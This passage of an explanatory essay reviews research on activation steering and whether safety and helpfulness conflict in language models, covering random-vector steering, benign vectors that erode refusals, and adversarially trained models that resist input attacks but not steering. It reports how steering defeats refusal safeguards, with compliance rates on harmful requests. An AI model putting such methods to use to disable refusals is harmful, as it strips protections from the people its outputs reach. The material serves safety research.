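The same difficulty came up years earlier in a debate about why neural networks do well on data they haven't seen. A popular explanation was that training finds "flat" minima, where the loss hardly rises if the weights change a little. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that many different weights compute the same function. In a network that uses the rectifier $\max(0, z)$, multiplying the weights that lead into a rectifier by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing the weights that lead out of it by $\alpha$ leaves the output unchanged for every input, but can make the minimum as sharp as one likes. Since this changes the flatness without changing how well the network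 does on new data, flatness, as researchers usually defined it, couldn't explain that performance.

Dinh and colleagues also prove that this rescaling divides the gradient for the incoming weights by $\alpha$ and multiplies the gradient for the outgoing weights by $\alpha$. As a result, the rescaling can turn agreement between two objectives into conflict.

Here is a small network in which that happens. It has one input $x$, a hidden value $h = \max(0, wx)$, and two outputs, $y_1 = v_1 h$ and $y_2 = v_2 h$. Objective A's loss is $2y_1 - y_2$, and objective B's is $y_1 - 2y_2$. The table compares two sets of weights at $x = 1$.

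| | Weights $(w, v_1, v_2)$ | Outputs | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 2, −1) | (−1, 1, −2) | 3 |
| Network 2 | (0.5, 2, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1, −0.5) | (−2, 0.5, −1) | −3 |

The networks give the same outputs for every $x$, but a small step of training on B also improves A in Network 1, while it makes A worse in Network 2.

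Both examples rely on the principle that a measure doesn't capture a property of a function if it gives different results for two descriptions of that function. Gradient conflict can differ between two such descriptions because it depends on the weights as well as the function they implement. The conflict is still real and can matter, since a developer who trained Network 2 on B would see A get worse.

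Different weights can also give a language model the same replies. In the feed-forward formula that Adila and colleagues use, for example, doubling $W_u$ and halving $W_d$ does not affect any reply. The score that Cai and colleagues gave to attention heads is less sensitive to rescaling because it uses a cosine, which ignores the overall length of a gradient. But stretching some dimensions of a head's query weights more than others, and shrinking the matching key weights to compensate, would generally change the cosine without changing what the head attends to.

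The amount of weight change also fails the test. Removing a component during a run changes no weights and editing the matrices changes them a good deal, yet the resulting function is the same. "No weight changed" therefore describes how someone produced the steered model, not what the model computes. This is another reason not to infer from it that the conflict lies outside the weights. It would be equally mistaken to argue that the conflict must lie in the weights because steering is equivalent to a weight edit and a prompt to a series of patches. Both arguments infer where the conflict lies from how we choose to describe the intervention.

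Looking at activations instead doesn't necessarily help. At $x = 1$, the hidden value is 1 in Network 1 and 0.5 in Network 2, so a measure based on its size would also give different results for two networks that behave identically.

However, the principle is easy to overuse, as later work on flatness shows. According to *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), other researchers built measures of sharpness that rescaling doesn't affect, and these again linked flatness to good performance on new data. A measure that depends on the description may therefore be a rough version of one that doesn't. The same paper reports synthetic tasks in which both flat and sharp models generalised perfectly, so the link isn't strict even with the new measures.

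### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompts can't do everything steering can, despite the equivalences between steering, prompts and weight edits. They prove that the internal states steering creates are almost never prompt-reachable, where a prompt-reachable state is one that some text would produce in the unmodified model.

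A model has a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list all its possible prompts. Each prompt produces one activation at a given place in the model. The activations that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, a little like the whole numbers on a line. Starting at 3 and moving a random distance has zero chance of landing exactly on another whole number.

Researchers calculate a real steering vector from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between the steered activation for one prompt and the ordinary activation for another as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random choice has zero probability of hitting. Mishra and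 colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights for which the distance is not zero, and they construct one.

It follows that, with probability one, a model with randomly chosen starting weights has no such coincidence. The paper extends this to trained models using an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues. Even if someone chooses a vector specifically to match another prompt's activation at one position, the activations differ again at the next position with probability one.

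Mishra and colleagues tested three small models, with between 0.5 billion and about 1 billion parameters, using one steering vector that affects refusal and one that gives the model a malicious persona. They first tried to recover text from activations by testing every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one produced the right activation, then moving to the next position. This method recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. When they instead chose the token with the nearest activation at each position, they mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model replied to the recovered text as it would without steering.

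This method assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original. To relax that assumption, the researchers put up to 64 example exchanges in front of a request. With enough examples, the models often stopped refusing, as they did under steering. But the activations were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and moved further away as examples were added. Some of this may be due to the amount of added text, but it suggests that prompting and steering produce similar behaviour through different changes in the activations.

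The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that three of the models answered as written, with a simple input attack, and under steering. One of these models is a version of Llama 3 8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to behave safely anyway.

| Model | No attack | Simple input attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
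| Gemma 3 1B | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3 8B, adversarially trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

The adversarially trained model resisted the input attack completely, but steering worked on it almost as often as on the ordinary one. Mishra and colleagues conclude that a model's vulnerability to steering is not evidence that users could defeat it with text. That seems right, but the table supports it only for one simple attack, and a model that withstands that attack can still fail against a more elaborate one. Mishra and colleagues also judged the input attack by matching phrases, and Gemma's score of 0.48 with no attack suggests that the count may be too high.

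The theorem covers nearly every steering vector, including one a billionth of the usual length. Such a vector would also take the model to a state that no prompt produces, but the reply would be the same as before. So being unreachable by prompts can't be what makes steering effective. The distance to the nearest reachable state matters more, as does how much the reply changes over that distance, and the theorem covers neither. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. They also note that their proof doesn't cover quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at low precision and so could in principle let a steered state exactly match a prompted one, though their tests gave similar results on a model with 4-bit weights.

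### Similar behaviour from different states

Different states can lead to the same reply. In the two-signal model that refuses when $2h_1 - h_2$ is positive, the activations $(1, 3)$ and $(0.5, 2)$ both give a score of $-1$. A prompt may therefore reproduce the steered behaviour even if it can't reproduce the steered state.

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026), a piece of text made models answer in German almost exactly as a steering vector did. How closely prompting and steering match depends on the behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for giving a model a personality trait, and prompting a Llama model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. The paper's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has but can't easily supply detailed knowledge, which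 a prompt draws out by naming the person.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, go further and propose a single account of both. They treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am playing this character". Steering changes how likely the concept seems before the model has seen any evidence. Examples in the prompt are the evidence. If $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ the number of examples, the log-odds of behaving according to the concept are

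$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting belief, $a$ and $\gamma$ set how much steering and examples count, respectively, and $\alpha$ makes each new example count for less than the one before.

The effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, but not in probability. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of $-4$ for answering in rhyme, which is a probability of about 2 per cent. If either steering or a few rhyming examples add 2 to the log-odds, the probability rises to 12 per cent. If both are used, the log-odds rise to 0 and the probability to 50 per cent. This is why the same modest push can have little visible effect in one context and a large effect in another.

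Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to yes-or-no questions about five personas, three of them harmful. They then predicted the answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, and the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. They also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more likely choice, with a correlation of 0.97.

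That is impressive for a formula with four adjustable numbers, but it describes averages over many questions and holds only for moderate steering, not for stronger vectors. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues used only one way of making steering vectors and only concepts with two alternatives. The word "belief" also goes beyond the data, which are probabilities of saying yes or no.

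Mishra and colleagues object that steering and in-context examples can't be the same mechanism, because steering leads to internal states that no set of examples can produce. This doesn't refute the formula, which predicts the model's replies and doesn't require the internal states to be identical. Bigelow and colleagues derive the steering term from the idea that both methods move the model along one shared internal direction, and the objection has more force against that idea.

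But the growing distances that Mishra and colleagues measured don't refute that idea either, because total distance includes differences that don't affect the reply. Suppose the first entry of an activation determines the behaviour and the second records how much text came before. The model starts at $(0, 0)$. Steering moves it to $(3, 0)$, and a long list of examples moves it to $(3, 10)$. The examples change the first entry exactly as much as steering does, but they leave the model 10 units from the steered state, when it started only 3 units away.

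A better test would compare only the component along the steering direction. The little evidence of this kind for refusal is mixed. The adversarial suffix in the single-direction study lowered that component, as expected if the direction is shared, but the reworded requests that Chua and colleagues examined avoided refusal even though the component stayed high.

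## Telling a fragile safeguard from a conflict of objectives

Many experiments on refusal show that the safeguard can be disabled, but not that it was making the model less capable at other tasks. This is true of the best-known one, in which Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from the activations. The models stopped refusing, but their scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, so the result gives no evidence that refusal had been limiting those abilities.

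Brakes can also make an engine work harder. If the pads rub on the wheels, the car burns more fuel on every trip, and the tighter the brakes, the more it burns. A mechanic would discover this by adjusting the brakes and measuring fuel use, which doesn't depend on how easily someone could cut the brake cable.

### What would show a conflict

If steering a model to be more helpful also makes it less safe, this is evidence of a conflict only if researchers chose the steering vector for its effect on helpfulness. A vector chosen because it stops refusals will do so whether or not the two objectives conflict. Safety should also fall further as the steering gets stronger, and further than it does in a matched-norm control, which uses a random vector of the same length.

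Some algebra shows how to tell opposition from damage. Let $S(m)$ be a measure of safety when someone adds a vector with strength $m$. For modest strengths,

$$S(m) \approx S(0) + a\,m + b\,m^2.$$

$a$ is the slope of safety in the direction of the push. If the push makes the model more helpful and $a$ is negative, helpfulness and safety conflict in that direction, and pushing the opposite way should make the model safer. The term $b\,m^2$ is the same for $m$ and $-m$, so a negative $b$ means that pushing either way does damage. For random vectors, $a$ is positive as often as negative, so it averages out and leaves mostly the damage.

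Steering a model both towards and away from an aim separates opposition from damage. Suppose the model scores 90 for safety without steering, 70 when steered towards the aim and 94 when steered away from it. The opposition is half the difference between the steered scores, $(70 - 94)/2 = -12$. The damage is 8, because the steered scores average 82, which is 8 below the unsteered score.

The test looks for opposition inside a trained model, so it doesn't apply to request-level conflict.

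### Pushing in random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, gave 100 harmful requests to models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon 3 families, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, while adding vectors that pointed in random directions. Harmful compliance, the share of these requests that get a harmful answer, rose from 0 per cent to between 2 and 27 per cent in the first version of the paper, and to between 1 and 13 per cent in the revised version.

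Another language model classified the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe, so they don't inflate these figures. Korznikov and colleagues checked 100 of its "harmful" verdicts against human judgements and found six wrong.

A random direction serves no objective, so nothing in this experiment competes with safety. The refusals failed because something disturbed the computation, as one would expect of a fragile safeguard. The effect didn't grow steadily with strength, because very strong pushes made the replies incoherent. The measurement also exaggerates the asymmetry, because compliance started at zero and vectors that made a model more cautious couldn't lower the average.

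Most random pushes did not produce a harmful answer, but a rate of a few per cent adds up over many requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random vectors each made the model answer at least five of the 100 requests it had refused.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. One of the most harmful features stood for "brand identity", which would not look dangerous to someone reviewing a list of concepts. In some comparisons, the features raised compliance by 1 to 4 points more than random vectors did. Over the full set of requests, however, compliance was 4.6 per cent with both, so steering towards a harmless concept was about as bad for safety as steering in a random direction.

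The failures were also scattered across features. The most harmful feature defeated the refusal on 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that defeated one refusal usually didn't defeat another. If safety and some other objective opposed each other along a feature's direction, we would expect that feature to weaken refusals fairly generally. Instead, each refusal seems to be vulnerable to different features.

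The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine of 0.027 with a refusal direction. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so there was almost no alignment. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the features don't work simply by pushing against that direction. They checked only these 30, so the result can't show whether alignment predicts harm across all 1,000 features.

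These experiments show how much safety a model loses when it is steered with a random vector or an unrelated concept such as "brand identity". Neither represents helpfulness, so the experiments can't rule out a conflict between safety and helpfulness.

### Steering for benign aims

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied aims that a developer might really have. One vector was meant to stop models refusing harmless requests, and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard format that other programs can read. Both worked on the three models tested. In Gemma 7B, for instance, the refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 18 to 1 per cent, and the share of replies in valid JSON rose from 69 to 81 per cent.

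Both vectors also made the models less safe. On 400 harmful requests, the first vector raised Llama 3 8B's compliance rate from 2 to 38.5 per cent, and the JSON vector raised Llama 2 7B's from 0 to 11.5 per cent. Steering made Llama 2 more vulnerable to an automated attack that rewrites requests. The attack succeeded 77 per cent of the time without steering, 95 per cent with the first vector and 89 per cent with the JSON vector.

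The larger effect is weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. Xiong and colleagues made the first vector using only harmless instructions, but it is the reverse of a refusal direction, so adding it makes the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests less often. This shows that the model doesn't separate the two kinds of refusal, not that better answers to harmless questions require worse behaviour on harmful ones.

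The JSON vector is a fairer test, since developers want valid JSON for its own sake. This aim could plausibly compete with refusal, because a JSON reply usually opens with a bracket and a refusal with something like "I'm sorry", and the first token can't be both. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens and much less after that. This resembles the finding that an instruction to answer with a single letter suppresses refusal. But a model can refuse in valid JSON, so the conflict over how a reply begins need not extend to whether the model helps.

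The main experiments compare steered models with unsteered ones, but not with models steered by random vectors. The 11.5 per cent figure is within the range that Korznikov and colleagues found for random vectors, although they used different requests and mostly different models. The JSON result could therefore come from opposition between the objectives, damage caused by steering, or both.

Xiong and colleagues explain their results in terms of a "safety margin". Suppose a model refuses when a score $w \cdot h$ is above a threshold, where $h$ is the activation and $w$ is a fixed direction. Adding $mv$ to $h$ changes the score by $m(w \cdot v)$. If a request scores 2 points above the threshold, its margin is 2, and lowering the score by 3 stops the refusal. The model would still refuse a request with a margin of 5 after the same change.

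The formula represents fragility and conflict separately. A fragile safeguard has small margins, so it fails under many kinds of push. In a conflict, $w \cdot v$ tends to be negative specifically for the vectors that make a model more helpful. A model could have either problem or both, and counting defeated refusals doesn't show which.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who compared safety regions in weights, came closer to measuring $w \cdot v$ in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families towards and away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then measured harmful compliance on 100 requests, both as written and with two simple prompt attacks.

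Steering typically changed harmful compliance by less than 15 percentage points when there was no attack. Under attack, it raised compliance by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait being steered. Steering towards sycophancy generally made models less safe, but steering towards coordination with other AIs surprisingly made them safer.

A steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction predicted its effect on harmful compliance better than its name did. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a line relating that cosine to how fast harmful compliance rose with steering strength. In five of the six models, the cosine accounted for at least 85 per cent of the variation in this rate between vectors. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no relationship. The published figures are for the attack that showed the clearest effect, and judging from the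 statistics, each line was fitted to only about nine vectors.

This looks much more like opposition than the random-vector results do. The more closely a vector lines up with the refusal direction, the larger its effect, and vectors that point against that direction have the opposite effect. A random vector would have a cosine near zero with the refusal direction, so the fitted line also shows that vectors opposed to refusal do more harm than a typical random vector.

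However, these vectors specifically oppose refusal, and to very different degrees. Self-awareness isn't a kind of helpfulness, and some equally benign traits strengthened refusal. The audit shows that a benign vector erodes safety to the extent that it pushes the model away from refusing. If safety and helpfulness were conflicting objectives, vectors that make models more helpful would generally have to push them away from refusing too.

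Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to how closely a steering vector aligns with the refusal direction. On their fitted lines, lowering the vector's cosine with that direction by 0.1 adds about 4 points of harmful compliance per unit of steering strength in Llama 2 7B and about 19 points in Qwen2.5 32B. Some of this gap may come from the units, because a unit of strength is a bigger push in a model with longer steering vectors.

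A later study, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), lets us separate opposition from damage as in the example above. Li and Kasneci steered three models towards and away from corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. The first two columns of figures in the table give the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, under one prompt attack at the strongest steering they used, averaged over the three traits. The last two columns split this change into a part that reverses with the direction of steering and a part that doesn't.

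| Model | Towards the traits | Away from the traits | Reversing part | Non-reversing part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +27.3 | −17.0 | 22.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +33.0 | −8.9 | 21.0 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +36.7 | +13.2 | 11.8 | 25.0 |

In the two Qwen models, most of the change reverses when the steering direction is reversed, as it would if the vectors pushed against refusal. In Llama, steering in either direction made the model less safe, and about two-thirds of the change is of the kind that damage produces. Some vectors may still push against refusal in Llama, since the averages could obscure this if one trait weakened refusal when steered one way and another trait did so when steered the other way. Llama also rarely complied with harmful requests before steering, so no vector could reduce its compliance much. Even so, steering seems to weaken refusal in a specific direction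 in the Qwen models, while Llama seems more generally fragile.

### Does a separable cost count as conflict?

If a steering vector erodes safety because part of it points against refusal, removing that part should prevent the erosion. Li and colleagues tested this by subtracting each vector's component along the refusal direction. The average change in harmful compliance, whether up or down, shrank by 15 to 25 per cent in the larger models and by 11 per cent in the smallest. This is causal evidence that the component matters, but most of the effect came from elsewhere.

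A component can predict at least 85 per cent of the variation between vectors and yet cause only about a fifth of the effect if it varies together with another component that matters more. Suppose a vector's effect on refusal is $p + 4q$, where $p$ is its component along the known refusal direction and $q$ is its component along another direction. If $q$ always equals $p$, then $p$ predicts the effect perfectly, but removing $p$ leaves $4q$, which is four-fifths of the effect. Li and colleagues likewise suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may recreate the component after it is removed.

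Li and Kasneci therefore used an optimisation procedure to find the direction whose removal best restored refusal of harmful requests, within limits on how much the vector's intended effect could change and how many extra harmless requests the model could refuse. The table shows average harmful compliance, in per cent, across the three traits and seven conditions (no attack and six different prompt attacks).

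| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction recovered nearly half of the lost safety in Qwen2.5 14B but only about 15 per cent in the other two models. Removing the learned direction recovered almost all of it in Llama and more than all of it in both Qwen models. The result held for three kinds of attack that the search had not used.

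The vectors also still produced the intended trait after the removal, with 105 per cent of their original effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen2.5 14B. On harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, the refusal rate was up to about 4 percentage points higher with the cleaned vectors than with the original ones, but never more than about 3 points above the unsteered model's.

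Li and Kasneci conclude that the loss of safety can be separated from the benefit. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because almost any conflict allows such a separation if we give up some of the benefit. Suppose a small push $x$ changes safety by $(5, 0) \cdot x$ and the intended trait by $(-3, 4) \cdot x$. These are the conflicting gradients from the earlier example, now applied to activations. The push $(-3, 4)$ raises the trait by 25 and lowers safety by 15. Setting its first entry to zero gives $(0, 4)$, which raises the trait by 16 and doesn't affect safety. So 64 per cent of the benefit survives with no loss of safety, even though the two aims conflict. The whole benefit would be lost only if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

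We can measure the conflict between an aim and safety by how much of the benefit must be given up to preserve safety. In this example, the loss is 36 per cent. In Llama and Qwen2.5 7B, there was no loss on average, so the aim and safety did not conflict. The original vector weakened safety in a way the aim did not require. The result for Qwen2.5 14B is less clear, because steering towards the traits kept only about 75 per cent of its effect. The aim and safety may still partly conflict in that model, or a better procedure might have preserved more of the effect.

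In several cases, removing the harmful part of the vector made the intended effect stronger, and Li and Kasneci describe the vector's two parts as "partially competing". But if removing one part improves both safety and the intended trait, those two objectives do not conflict in these cases.

Such a repair has limits. When Li and Kasneci cleaned the corrigibility vector for Llama without either restriction, harmful compliance fell only about 2 points further than with both. Refusals of harmless requests rose to 50 points above the unsteered level, and the intended effect reversed. The procedure rewards refusal words, so it kept making them more likely when there was hardly any harmful compliance left to remove. Still, as in the thermostat example, safety and helpfulness could be compatible in a carelessly steered model and conflict in one that already does well on both.

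None of this settles whether helpfulness conflicts with safety, because corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness aren't measures of helpfulness. A direct test would be to steer a model with vectors that improve its ordinary work, steer it with random vectors of the same length for comparison, and measure harmful compliance with both kinds of vector in both directions. The next step would be to clean the vectors and measure how much of the improvement in ordinary work remained.

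### Steering towards safety

One can also increase safety and see how helpfulness changes. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) derive mathematical bounds on both the change in safety and the change in helpfulness in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*.

They score a model's behaviour as $B$, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. A model that answers well 75 per cent of the time and badly 25 per cent of the time has $B = 0.5$. If $B_0$ is the score without steering and $r$ is the strength of steering, their theorem states that

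$$B \geq \tanh\left(\Delta\lambda\, r + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much a unit of steering changes the last layer's activations, and $\Delta$ measures how clearly that change separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. $\tanh$ rises steeply around zero and levels off towards 1, and $\operatorname{arctanh}$ is its inverse.

If $B_0 = 0.5$ and $\Delta\lambda = 1$, then $\operatorname{arctanh} 0.5 \approx 0.55$, and the bound without steering is $\tanh 0.55 = 0.50$, the score the model already has. At $r = 1$ the bound is $\tanh 1.55 \approx 0.91$, which corresponds to about 96 per cent aligned answers. At $r = 2$ it is 0.99, so the second unit of steering adds much less than the first.

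The paper's proof, however, ends with $\Delta\lambda/2$ where the theorem has $\Delta\lambda$. The smaller figure follows from the assumptions, under which steering multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda r}$. In the example, the odds rise from 3 to 1 to about 8.2 to 1, which gives $B \approx 0.78$ instead of 0.91. The curve has the same shape, but it takes twice as much steering to reach the same value of $B$. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the same pattern to personas, with steering adding a steady amount to the log-odds.

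For helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues use the probability that a model answers a question correctly. If that is $P_0$ without steering, then with the constants gathered into $c$ and $k$, the bound is

$$P \leq \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1 - P_0)\, c\, \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2 r^2\right)}.$$

Since $r$ appears only as $r^2$, the bound falls slowly at first and then faster. With $P_0 = 0.8$ and $c = k = 0.5$, it is 0.89 at $r = 0$, 0.88 at $r = 1$, 0.84 at $r = 2$ and 0.73 at $r = 4$. A small amount of steering should therefore improve alignment a good deal while reducing helpfulness very little.

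The bound is loose, though. It starts at 0.89 when the true figure is 0.80, and it doesn't drop below 0.80 until $r$ is about 2.8. Up to that point, helpfulness could improve without violating the bound. The bound also holds only with some probability, which is 80 per cent if ten candidate tokens account for most of the model's prediction.

Both results assume that the change in the last layer grows in proportion to $r$, which Wolf and colleagues found to be roughly true of Llama 2 13B when the steering was not too strong. The alignment bound also assumes that this change favours every aligned answer over every misaligned one by at least $\Delta$. They checked this only for averages, on three harmful instructions for each version of the model. They estimated $\Delta\lambda$ at between 0.1 and 0.4, whereas fitting the curve to the models' behaviour required values between 0.5 and 3. They attribute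 the gap to the range of strengths over which they measured, but it means the theory predicts the shape of the curve better than its steepness.

Wolf and colleagues' most important assumption here is that, on questions unrelated to the behaviour being steered, steering adds random noise to the scores of the leading candidate answers, favouring neither the right answer nor the wrong ones.

Noise lowers accuracy even though it favors no answer on average. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.5 and two wrong ones have 0.25 each. Steering adds $x$ to the score of one wrong answer and subtracts $x$ from the other. Because probabilities depend on exponentials of the scores, the first wrong answer gains more than the second loses. The right answer's probability falls to 0.47 with $x = 0.5$ and to 0.39 with $x = 1$, so doubling $x$ makes the loss nearly four times as large. Reversing the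 sign of $x$ swaps the two wrong answers, so the right one loses just as much.

The loss of helpfulness in the theorem has the quadratic term $b\,m^2$ from the test for conflict, but not the linear term $a\,m$. It is general damage from disturbing a system that was working well. If safety and helpfulness opposed each other on these questions, steering towards safety would systematically lower the right answer's score. For small pushes, the loss would then be roughly proportional to the size of the push, and steering away from safety would improve accuracy.

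The theorem can't show that this doesn't happen, because its noise assumption already excludes it. The experiments are more informative. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B and its chat version with vectors for harmfulness and racism while the models answered questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the right answer was highest near zero steering and fell as steering increased in either direction. Performance on programming tasks followed the same pattern. Steering sometimes raised the right answer's score relative to the other answers and sometimes lowered it, much as random noise would.

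International law and programming are far from anything a safety-trained model would refuse, so this supports the noise assumption only where a conflict was least likely. But when a harmless question sounds dangerous, a push towards refusing will systematically lower the score of a helpful answer. Li and colleagues found that the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, reduced harmful compliance in Qwen models and sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. The self-awareness vector, which points the other way, reduced those refusals and made the models less safe. Along the refusal direction, then, the loss of helpfulness reflects a trade-off with safety and isn't just noise.

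## Whether a conflict can be located in activations

Pushing a model along its refusal direction makes it safer but less helpful, but this does not show that the conflict between safety and helpfulness lies in that direction. A vector that changes how a model behaves may not be one the model relies on, and other vectors may work just as well. Locating the conflict in that direction would be a more definite result than any from searching the weights, where researchers have found no stable safety region.

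### Reading a signal, changing it and using it

Decoding a signal means predicting it from a model's activations, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Control means that altering an activation changes the model's behaviour. Location here means that the model uses the activation to produce the behaviour when nobody intervenes.

Even in a model with three activations, the ones that carry a signal can differ from the ones that affect the output when changed. Suppose that on every input $h_1$ carries some signal, $h_2$ is a copy of $h_1$, $h_3$ is zero, and the output is $h_1 + h_3$.

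| Activation | Can a probe read the signal? | Does adding to it change the output? | Does the model ordinarily use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $h_2$ | Yes | No | No |
| $h_3$ | No | Yes | No |

A probe works as well on $h_2$ as on $h_1$, and adding 5 to $h_3$ has the same effect as adding 5 to $h_1$. Setting each activation to zero correctly identifies $h_1$, because only zeroing $h_1$ changes the output. But this test fails if the model has a backup route that takes over when $h_1$ is set to zero.

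Reblitz-Richardson found something like $h_2$ in OLMo-3 7B. A probe for moral content was 100 per cent accurate at all 25 stages of training examined, so the information was present. The swaps between matched requests described earlier are a better test of whether refusal uses this information than adding a vector would be, because the model itself produced the inserted values. The table gives the share of a full swap's effect that remained when the swap covered only the leading directions of the moral information. The effects are on the model's internal signals for judgement and refusal, not on its replies.

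| Directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

A probe could read the moral information perfectly, but about three-quarters of what moved the refusal signal lay outside that information. The first direction accounted for more of the variation between matched requests than any other direction, yet swapping it alone had almost no effect. The most visible difference between two sets of activations is therefore not necessarily the one the model uses.

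The gap between the columns is less certain than it looks. Reblitz-Richardson estimated a closely related difference between judgement and refusal at 0.21, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. There is better evidence that the refusal column levels off, since it did so in two separate sets of requests.

### Many vectors with the same effect

A further problem with control is that different vectors may have the same effect on behaviour. In *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from longer or shorter versions of it, has the same effects on every prompt at every strength. They argue that steering vectors are generally not identifiable.

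Their main argument concerns small pushes. If $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength, the model's output scores change from $o_0$ to approximately

$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where the matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, records how much each output score rises when each entry of the activation rises slightly. If some vector $n$ satisfies $Jn = 0$, adding it has no effect on the output. Then $v$, $v + n$ and $v + 2n$ all do the same thing, and so do infinitely many others. The vectors that $J$ sends to zero form its null space.

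For example, take a model with three activations, two output scores and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad n = (1,\ 1,\ -1).$$

The vector $v = (2, 0, 0)$ changes the outputs by $(2, 0)$. So do $v + n = (3, 1, -1)$ and $v - n = (1, -1, 1)$.

This matters for conflict because researchers often compare steering vectors by their cosines. Let $u = (0, 2, 0)$ be a vector for another aim, which changes the outputs by $(0, 2)$. Its cosine is 0 with $v$, 0.30 with $v + n$, and −0.58 with $v - n$. A researcher who used the cosine to judge how two aims relate could conclude that they support each other, oppose each other, or do neither, depending on which of the three equivalent vectors they used.

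Venkatesh and Kurapath explicitly assume that the model's computation is smooth enough for the linear approximation, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out differences in the trait, and that steering can affect the output at all. None of these assumptions guarantees that a null space exists. In a model with about 4,000 activations at each position and 50,000 output scores, the zero vector could in principle be the only one that $J$ maps to zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large null space because a model's outputs vary in far fewer ways than the number of scores suggests. This makes it likely that some directions have very little effect, but not that any have exactly zero effect.

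The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. If a second prompt had

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

then $n$ would change its outputs by $(0, 1)$, and the three vectors would no longer be equivalent. A vector has to lie in the null space for every prompt to be undetectable, which is a much stronger requirement. The argument is convincing for small pushes on similar prompts, and less so for large pushes on prompts of every kind.

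A supporting argument is that one can transform a model's activations and change the next layer's weights to compensate. As with the networks that Dinh and colleagues rescaled, this shows that a vector has no meaning apart from the weights around it. But changing the weights does not provide a second vector for the same frozen model, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they cannot construct the transformation without retraining.

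### How strong is the experimental evidence?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for formality, politeness and humour. They altered each vector by adding a random component at right angles to it, then compared the text the models produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. They scored the text with lists of marker words and features such as sentence length.

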